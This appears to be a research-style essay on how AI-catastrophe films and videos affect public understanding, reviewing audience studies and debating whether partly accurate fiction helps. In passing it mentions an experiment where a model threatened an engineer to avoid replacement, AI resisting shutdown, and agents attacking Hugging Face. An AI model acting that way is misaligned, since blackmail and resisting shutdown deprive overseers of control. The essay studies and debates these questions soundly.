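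The last claim, made by the journalist Karen Hao, is that data centres put people at risk of running out of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt points out that Hao had to correct a figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. Weiss-Blatt also cites Maricopa County in Arizona, where data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses used 29 billion, about 32 times as much. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reports that most AI data centres may use less water than some early estimates claimed, but that in some places they have hurt local supplies. A county total can't rule out a shortage in one town, though such a shortage would be a poor basis for a general warning.

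Each of these errors came from a speaker dropping a qualification, such as "in a fictional test" or "in some places", rather than from a plot. The shortened lines work in a fast montage. Viewers may be less suspicious of them than of anything in *Transcendence*, because they know that Hollywood invents things, whereas the people in a documentary are real experts. Pupils who watched *The Core* believed the nonsense about microwaves partly because a professor said it. A single sentence could correct each error, and in the experiments on history films, naming the particular error was what worked.

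### Paying people who already have an audience

Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety for a YouTube channel with more than 300,000 subscribers, made one about the same blackmail experiment, and hardly anyone watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the event in Berkeley where he told this story. More recently, Spartz has moved from news about AI companies to stories about how a superhuman AI might take over the world.

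The event marked the end of an eight-week fellowship for people who already made popular videos, including former climate activists and a woman who used to talk about novels on TikTok. At least 60% of what they produced during the programme had to cover AI's effects on society, such as catastrophe or automation at work. For the previous decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks and other elite institutions to take AI risk seriously. In 2025 and 2026, some organisations turned to the public. The Future of Life Institute started a programme to fund digital media, for which it planned to spend $100,000 a month, and had supported 30 projects.

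Paying other channels to cover AI risk is attractive because it can reach far more viewers. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. An episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's popular science programme, got 1.8 million with ControlAI's sponsorship.

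View counts are a weak measure, since they don't show whether people stayed for the explanation or understood it correctly. The comparison does show that using someone else's audience is far more effective than trying to build one. It also bears on Kaj_Sotala's hope that interested viewers would go and read more. Almost nobody watched ControlAI's own videos, which were available to anyone the sponsored ones had made curious, though some of those people may have gone to books or other websites instead.

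Creators face some of the same pressures as screenwriters. One of the sponsored videos is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Spartz could measure the effect of the word "murder", while a film studio has to wait for the box office. Ladish told the audience in Berkeley that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people, and that he starts conversations in bars by saying he thinks we might all die. That may be the only way to start, but it tells the listener how worried Ladish is without explaining why.

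Paying a creator doesn't guarantee that they will agree, either. Green told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it's silly to believe AI would kill us and that he wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions. His viewers may trust him more for it.

### Tests of articles, videos and a public lecture

Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes a study of how shorter items affect people's worries. Alexia Georgiadis ran it for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online, in ten surveys of 50 people. They answered questions about human extinction, read a news article or watched a video about the danger from AI, and answered the questions again.

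Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction than they had before, or named it for the first time. That share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

The study had no control group. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will think of AI when asked again what might cause extinction, and they can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. The 40% figure may also be too high, because the study counted people who moved AI up the list but treated those who moved it down as showing no effect. If the video did nothing, but 30% of participants ranked AI differently the second time out of mere inconsistency, half of them higher and half lower, the study would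 still report that awareness had risen in 15% of participants. Such inconsistency can't explain the rise in the average estimate, which is therefore better evidence. Georgiadis didn't test how long these changes lasted.

A smaller pilot study by Noah Wilson had similar results. After a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe from AI, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation.

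Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of some 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

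| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40% did, so the results can't be extended to people who wouldn't have come. Soares gave the speech and was one of the two people who reported on it, although the answers were anonymous. The pattern in the table is still plausible, since an argument has most effect on people who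 haven't heard it, but the fall among experts amounts to two people.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out everything else

Many critics of films and articles about AI catastrophe object to fear of a speculative disaster because it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's catastrophic dangers, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

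The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5, in both experiments that used the scale. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment it rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact present harms would have 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. This effect didn't appear in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

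The control group and sample size make this much stronger evidence than the before-and-after studies, but it covers only a few headlines and the minutes after people read them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts that the result counts against distraction in individual minds, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee has limited time, so it can't investigate two concerns as easily as a person can worry about both.

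### Worried people who do nothing

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from the Seismic Foundation, that concern about AI has risen without anybody acting on it. The foundation's members are marketing specialists who work on AI safety, so they would presumably have liked warnings of extinction to work. In various polls, a steady 60% or so of people say that losing control of AI concerns them. But when asked about important problems, people rank AI well below war, unemployment and the climate, and few search the internet for "AI extinction".

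The paper offers psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death and underestimate exponential growth. They also engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* give people something to picture, but according to the paper, they also lead people to group the danger with supervillains.

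To find out what would work better, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last overall. Its highest ranking was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

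This method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last. Someone willing to sign a petition after reading any of the 18 would still have to pick the weakest of every four. The result shows that a campaigner with room for only one sentence should probably use it to talk about jobs or children, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction leave people unmoved. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single unpopular sentence about using AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

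The argument about death also has a gap. According to the paper, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did mobilise the public because audiences knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, so the danger didn't feel abstract. That explains why lack of personal experience wasn't an obstacle, but a film about nuclear war is also a very strong reminder of death. If such reminders put people off, *The Day After* should have failed. The lack of a familiar example seems to be the more important obstacle, and it may be shrinking. When Engagious tested scripts in the summer of 2026, the one that described a real attack by AI agents persuaded many more listeners.

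Giving people something to do may also matter. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of a master's dissertation at Oxford, describes a study of 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message made people see a greater risk, but convincing them that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it.

### What these studies didn't ask

Almost all of this research measured how worried people were, what they thought likely or which policies they would support. Like the surveys of film viewers, it mostly left out people's reasons. If a video had convinced somebody that AI will wake up and hate us, Georgiadis's survey would have counted that as raised awareness. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI, but didn't test whether people understood how AI might cause a catastrophe.

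The Harvard survey came closest, because it asked people how confident they were in their estimates. Confidence rose, most of all among those who had known little about the subject an hour earlier. Kestin and Soares took this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally be the effect of listening to a fluent speaker for an hour. The students who watched history films were often confident about details the films had got wrong.

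*The AI Doc* would be a good film to test because its makers designed it for people who know nothing about AI. A researcher could randomly assign some of these people to watch it and others to watch a documentary on another subject, then ask both groups two weeks later why the model in Anthropic's experiment threatened the engineer. "Because it was evil" and "because it was trying to avoid being replaced" are both frightening answers, but only the second would help a viewer judge a proposed safety rule.

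## Whether partial accuracy is a reasonable goal

Kaj_Sotala's modest standard for a good film was that it convey a couple of major ideas semi-accurately. Whether that is a sensible goal depends on what would have taken the film's place and on which ideas it gets wrong.

### What the film replaces

Suppose viewers of *Transcendence* scored an average of 35 out of 100 on a test of how well people understand AI risk, and similar people would have scored 30 after a cruder film, 40 after no film and 60 after a more accurate one. With these invented scores, *Transcendence* would be 5 points better than the cruder film, 5 points worse than no film and 25 points worse than the more accurate film.

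Kaj_Sotala called the film promising considering what Hollywood could have done, which compares the film's 35 with the 30. Kawoomba's "large net harm" compares the 35 with the 40, or with whatever people would score after reading the forum posts. Both could accept all these scores and both would be right, so they don't really disagree on that part.

They did disagree about whether the film would leave people above or below 40, though they shared a standard for what would be acceptable. Kawoomba had agreed that a film with a few roughly true ideas and some entertainment would be fine, but predicted that this one would also plant false ideas.

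"No film" is also an unclear baseline, because people who skip *Transcendence* may well watch another film with a killer robot rather than read Bostrom, and many have already seen *The Terminator*. A machine that heals the sick and slowly takes control of a town could be an improvement for somebody whose only picture of dangerous AI is a metal skeleton. The baseline changes over time too. Many of the Budapest students in the later interviews had used ChatGPT, and they relied less on films than the earlier group, so a new film now competes with more information than *Transcendence* did in 2014.

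The right baseline for judging a partly accurate film depends on who is making a choice. A director with a script and a release date can compare the film only with other versions of it. A donor who might fund a film should compare it with whatever else the money would buy, such as videos on a channel that already has an audience. A critic who writes that a finished film does more harm than good is comparing it with never having made the film, which nobody can choose anymore.

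### Errors that change a decision

One way to sort errors is to ask whether correcting the false belief would change the person's choice. For example, a viewer of several AI films might have to decide whether to support a bill requiring AI developers to test, before release, whether a system resists being shut down.

| False belief | What it could do to the viewer's decision | Seriousness |
|---|---|---|
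| Machines can travel through time | Nothing | Harmless |
| An AI is dangerous only if it hates people | The viewer drops the bill once a developer says its system has no feelings | Serious |
| A dangerous AI must have a robot body | The viewer wants tests for robots and none for software in a data centre | Serious |
| Heroes can stop an AI after it has taken power | The viewer sees no hurry and waits for an attack | Most serious |

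A simplification does not change what a viewer would decide. A film may show one AI where there would really be thousands of copies, but a viewer who believed this would have the same reasons to want the AI tested.

The belief that machines will hate us is harder to classify than the table suggests, because someone who holds it would probably support the bill at first, but for the wrong reason. The mistake only does damage later, when the developer assures people that its system does not hate them, which would mean little to anyone who understood instrumental convergence. A survey that asked about support for the bill would not detect this mistake.

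The late rescue seems the worst of the four because it encourages delay, and a government can't get the lost years back. A late rescue can work with some systems, though. People noticed and stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The belief becomes dangerous when viewers apply it to a superintelligence.

This ranking also makes sense only if AI risk is real enough to justify a law. LeCun, who doesn't expect a machine that never evolved to have a drive for power, might say that these films' most harmful error is showing the machine resist at all. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about which films are accurate enough, and research on audiences won't settle that disagreement.

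### Untrue models that help scientists

Scientists routinely and deliberately use untrue descriptions, which gives defenders of partly accurate films a respectable precedent. Elgin (2022) argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that such descriptions can help people understand what the full truth would obscure.

Her main example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT. It relates a gas's pressure p, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, with R a constant. The model behind it treats the molecules as spheres that don't attract each other. No such gas exists. Physicists also have a more accurate equation:

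pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

Here N is the number of molecules and k is another constant. The term with B corrects for forces between pairs of molecules, the term with C for forces among triplets, and so on. If B were 1 in some unit of volume, the first correction would be 0.1% for a gas filling 1,000 units and 10% for the same gas filling 10 units.

The simple law is very nearly right in the roomy container. Elgin goes further and thinks a student given the long equation there may understand less, because the extra terms make it look as if forces between molecules matter when they don't, while the simple law directs attention to what does matter.

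A second example is the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. Because the model ignores how any particular animal breeds, the same equations can describe cheetahs and gazelles, starfish and molluscs, or predatory lenders and needy borrowers. Someone with a perfect account of each pair might never notice what the pairs have in common.

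Elgin applies similar reasoning to art. *True Enough*, a review of her 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that she thinks a claim has to be close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand, and that literary fiction can give understanding even though it doesn't aim to be true. A work does this by making some feature of the world easy to see, as a paint sample shows a wall's colour despite being smaller than the wall.

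*2001: A Space Odyssey* fits this account well. A real AI system would have many copies, regular updates and company lawyers involved. The film leaves these out and shows only one machine, one mission and a few people who want to switch the machine off. This lets an audience see why a goal might lead to murder. The spaceship doesn't matter to that lesson, just as the shape of the molecules doesn't matter to the gas law.

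### Two objections

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reply that the false part of a model contributes only convenience. Anyone patient enough can start from the long equation, see that its extra terms are almost zero when V is large, and reach the same conclusion without assuming anything false. The simple law works only because the forces it leaves out are negligible, and it would mislead people if they weren't.

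They also deny that a falsehood earns credit just because it helps someone learn. Suppose some people can understand that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only if they believe that gas particles are thinking beings who have banished Einstein from their community. The belief helps them, but it would be odd to count it as good physics.

A film-maker can accept this objection. Kaj_Sotala never claimed that the false parts were instructive, and if they keep people watching for the true ones, they only need to be convenient. But Sullivan and Khalifa add that the products of ignorance and bias can be just as noticeable as those of careful work, and that making them noticeable often makes them more harmful. Kawoomba's complaint about striking pictures is a narrower version of this point.

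The other objection is more damaging to the comparison with films. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, points out that on Elgin's account people who use these falsehoods know they are false, and argues that people can accept a falsehood for a purpose without believing it. A chemist who uses pV = nRT knows that it ignores the attraction between molecules, and knows roughly when this will make the answer inaccurate. Cinema audiences know that a film is fiction, but nobody has told them which parts to disregard. In the experiments with history films, knowing that films are fictional did little to protect students from the films' errors.

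Elgin accepts that people can misread a model. Textbook diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show a long, thin ellipse, although the real orbit is almost a circle. Students who don't know this may conclude that winter comes when the Earth is far from the Sun. With a sentence of explanation, they can learn from the same drawing that the orbit is an ellipse without making that mistake.

A film about AI is like that diagram without its caption. Elgin's account therefore supports partly accurate films only if someone supplies the equivalent of a caption, which a cinema doesn't do but a teacher, a reviewer or a well-informed friend can. Binini, Huemer and Molinari, who write about thought experiments and fiction, mention a philosopher who doubted the likeness between the two because people use them in different contexts.

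### Adding up the effects

To judge a film as a whole, one has to weigh its good effects against its bad ones. A simple way to do it is:

net effect = w₁Δa₁ + w₂Δa₂ + … + r × g

For each belief, Δa is the change from the baseline in how many viewers out of 100 get it right, and w is how much the belief matters for decisions. r is how many of the 100 read more because of the film, and g is what each of them gains from that reading.

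Here is an example for a killer-robot film, with no film as the baseline. All the numbers are invented.

| What viewers could get right | Importance (w) | Change per 100 viewers (Δa) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could become far more capable than people | 3 | +20 | +60 |
| An AI may resist shutdown in order to reach its goal | 4 | +10 | +40 |
| An AI needs no hatred to be dangerous | 3 | −15 | −45 |
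| It may be impossible to stop such an AI late | 4 | −20 | −80 |
| Nobody can send a robot back in time | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Total before any reading | | | −25 |

Now suppose that 5 viewers in 100 read further and each gains 8 points, a bit more than half of the 14 a reader would gain by going from wrong to right on all of the first four beliefs. This adds 5 × 8 = 40 points and brings the film's score to +15.

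If only 2 viewers in 100 read further, they add 16 and the film's net effect is −9. The break-even point is 25 ÷ 8, or slightly more than 3 readers in 100. The result is just as sensitive to the weights. If 5 viewers read further, as before, but the belief about late rescue has an importance of 5, that row becomes −100 and the net effect is −5. Two people could therefore agree about all of the film's effects on its audience and still disagree about whether it did net good, because one of them thinks delay is slightly more dangerous.

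A film's value also depends on what the studio would otherwise have released. The +15 film is an improvement of 75 if it replaces one that would have scored −60, but a loss of 55 if it replaces a more accurate one that would have scored +70.

Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for a film about AI, and the number of readers is probably the most uncertain. ControlAI's YouTube figures give a rough idea of one route. A single video it sponsored elsewhere got about 200 times as many views as its own channel. Even if that video had produced all of the channel's views, the share would be far below the example's break-even point. Some viewers presumably went to other sources instead, but some of those sources would have misinformed them, which would make g smaller or even negative.

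The sum treats the beliefs as separate, but pupils who watched *The Core* used its correct geology as a reason to believe its nonsense about microwaves. If that happens often, the +60 in the first row may be partly responsible for the −80 in the fourth. The sum also counts every viewer equally, even though a question Ronald Reagan asked after watching *WarGames* led to a review of the military's computers. Finally, it measures only understanding, so a viewer who understands the danger perfectly but does nothing about it still gets the full score.

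### The "lost cause" argument

Kaj_Sotala's claim that hopelessly confused viewers were "a lost cause" is about what they would have understood without the film. If they could never have understood AI risk, the film did not change how accurately they understood it.

The argument works only if most of the people a film misleads couldn't have learned the truth. The experiments with history films count against this, because telling viewers about a specific error prevented most of the damage.

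Experts are another test, since they can understand counterintuitive ideas. In Field's survey, few of them knew instrumental convergence well, and the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas like it. That looks more like a lack of exposure than a lack of ability. Low concern could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who already think the subject is silly have little reason to read about it.

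A film can leave viewers worse off even if they would never have understood AI risk without it. Before the film, they might have said "I don't know" and left the question to others. Afterwards, they may be sure that a dangerous AI needs a body, and may vote accordingly. They are no less accurate than before, but their confidence in a mistaken belief can now affect a decision they would otherwise have left to others.

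A milder version of the argument does better. Orthia, in *How does science fiction television shape fans' relationships to science?*, reviews earlier research and reports that in most studies audiences treat fiction critically, use it as material for discussion, and rarely absorb its messages whole. If so, few viewers end up hopelessly confused, and the film's harm is smaller than Kawoomba feared. Most German viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* did think it exaggerated, which fits Orthia's account, but viewers who know that a film exaggerates can still be wrong about which parts are exaggerated.

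The argument is also hard to reconcile with Kaj_Sotala's hope that viewers will read up on the rest. Someone curious enough to do that might well have come across the subject without the film, through a friend or a news story. If we don't blame the film for confusion that would have arisen anyway, we can't credit it with informing people who would have learned about the subject anyway, so r should include only viewers who would otherwise have missed it.

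### Science fiction and careers

A few viewers may go beyond reading and take up science. Kaj_Sotala mentioned the belief that science fiction has drawn many people into science, but wasn't sure it was true. There is some evidence for it, and the largest share is about astronomy.

Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, surveyed people at Britain's National Astronomy Meeting. Her poster about exploding stars in science fiction had a blank area where attendees each placed a sticker to show how much they loved or loathed science fiction and how far it had influenced their career or life choices. Of the 239 who took part, 93% expressed an interest in science fiction and 69% reported some influence.

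These are high figures, but science fiction fans were surely more likely to stop at that poster, and 63% of the people attending in person left no sticker. The question also covered "life choices", a very broad term. In an earlier survey of Stanway's research group, some astronomers said their interest in science had come first. Others, mainly senior ones, said the Moon landings or factual programmes such as *The Sky at Night* had affected them more than fiction.

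A bigger problem is that Stanway asked only people who had already gone into the field. A study of how a film affects its audience has to start with viewers. Orthia came closer, using a science news page on Facebook to recruit 575 viewers of the television series *Doctor Who*.

| | Stanway | Orthia |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 239 people at an astronomy conference | 575 *Doctor Who* viewers, most with some science education |
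| What might have influenced them | Any science fiction | One series |
| Reported influence | 69%, on career or life choices | 9% on career, 13% on education |
| Reported no influence | Not comparable | 78% on career, 75% on education |

Orthia's respondents were also volunteers, and people with a story to tell may have been more likely to take part, so 9% is probably too high for viewers in general. Some of the stories are still convincing. One person switched from political science to astrophysics, and another credited an episode about oil rigs, along with the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for a degree in environmental science.

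All this evidence depends on people's memories of why they chose a career. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, an interview study that also found an influence on careers, warns that childhood influences are hard to separate from each other. The testimonies in Sigma Xi's *Did Science Fiction Influence You?* come mostly from the scientific society's emeritus members, looking back over decades. In HuffPost's *15 Real-Life Scientists Share Their Favorite Science Fiction Books, Movies*, Max Tegmark, one of Hawking's co-authors on the article about *Transcendence*, credits Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* with inspiring some of his research. But he was already a physicist, and the research was about the nature of reality.

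For AI risk, the best evidence is a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on catastrophic risks. It asked people who did or might do such work how they first encountered the ideas behind it. Someone they knew personally played a part in 79 of 217 cases. The write-up also discusses websites, philosophy classes, blogs and books, but no films. But respondents were describing their first contact with a particular intellectual movement, so someone who had seen *The Terminator* as a child would have had no reason to mention it.

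One work of fiction does come up in that survey, Yudkowsky's online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which the young wizard tries to think like a scientist. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes MIT students working on AI safety who publicly credit an adviser for their interest in the field but privately admit that it came from the novel. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that fiction can recruit people. The novel is a poor precedent for *Transcendence*, though, because its main subject is how to reason, and its readers could go on to a forum full of essays by the same author.

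Recruitment can also have unwelcome results. Scientific American's *The Science Inspired by Sci-Fi* features a pioneer of the gene-editing tool CRISPR who drew inspiration from a film in which gene editing creates "perfect" people. Similarly, a viewer of *Transcendence* might be inspired to build more powerful AI. Whether that is a gain depends on what the person then works on.

Even a very small number of new researchers could still matter. If 1 viewer in 100,000 took up AI safety research because of the film in the example, that would be 0.001 people per 100 viewers. One such career would then have to be worth 25,000 points to cancel the −25 by itself, as much as correcting all four important beliefs in about 1,800 people. That may seem plausible to someone who thinks the problem needs a few brilliant researchers, but probably not to someone who thinks it needs laws and voters.

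### What film-makers, advisers and commentators can do

A film-maker who wants to do some good should care more about which ideas are true than about how many. A target of two or three true ideas is too loose, because a film could meet it and still persuade people to wait for the robots to attack. Time travel can stay, but the machine's motive is worth changing. This is often easy, since a line or two can establish what somebody asked the machine to do and why people are now in its way, and *2001* shows that it needn't hurt the drama. The ending is harder to change, but the heroes can win before the machine has power, as they do in *Terminator 2*, or win in a way that makes clear how lucky they were.

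Scientific advisers usually arrive too late to change the plot, and they can easily spend their few days on processors and laboratory equipment. If accurate details make the rest of a film more credible, as the study of *The Core* suggests, an adviser who fixes only those details could make a misleading film more persuasive. The evidence is too weak to justify turning down the job, but an adviser who can change only one thing should try to correct the film's explanation of why the machine turns on people.

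Commentators can't change the film, so they should compare the effect of what they write with that of saying nothing. In the invented example, increasing the number of readers from 2 in 100 to 5 changed the net effect of the same film from −9 to +15, and whoever writes the page that curious viewers find has some influence over both r and g. The page should be published before the film opens, since interest in global warming websites began to rise before *The Day After Tomorrow* came out. The writer should also explain which part of the film is wrong and what to believe instead. For most killer-robot films, a reviewer could explain in two sentences that the machine wouldn't need to hate anyone to fight the people switching it off, and that by the time it was fighting them it might be too late.
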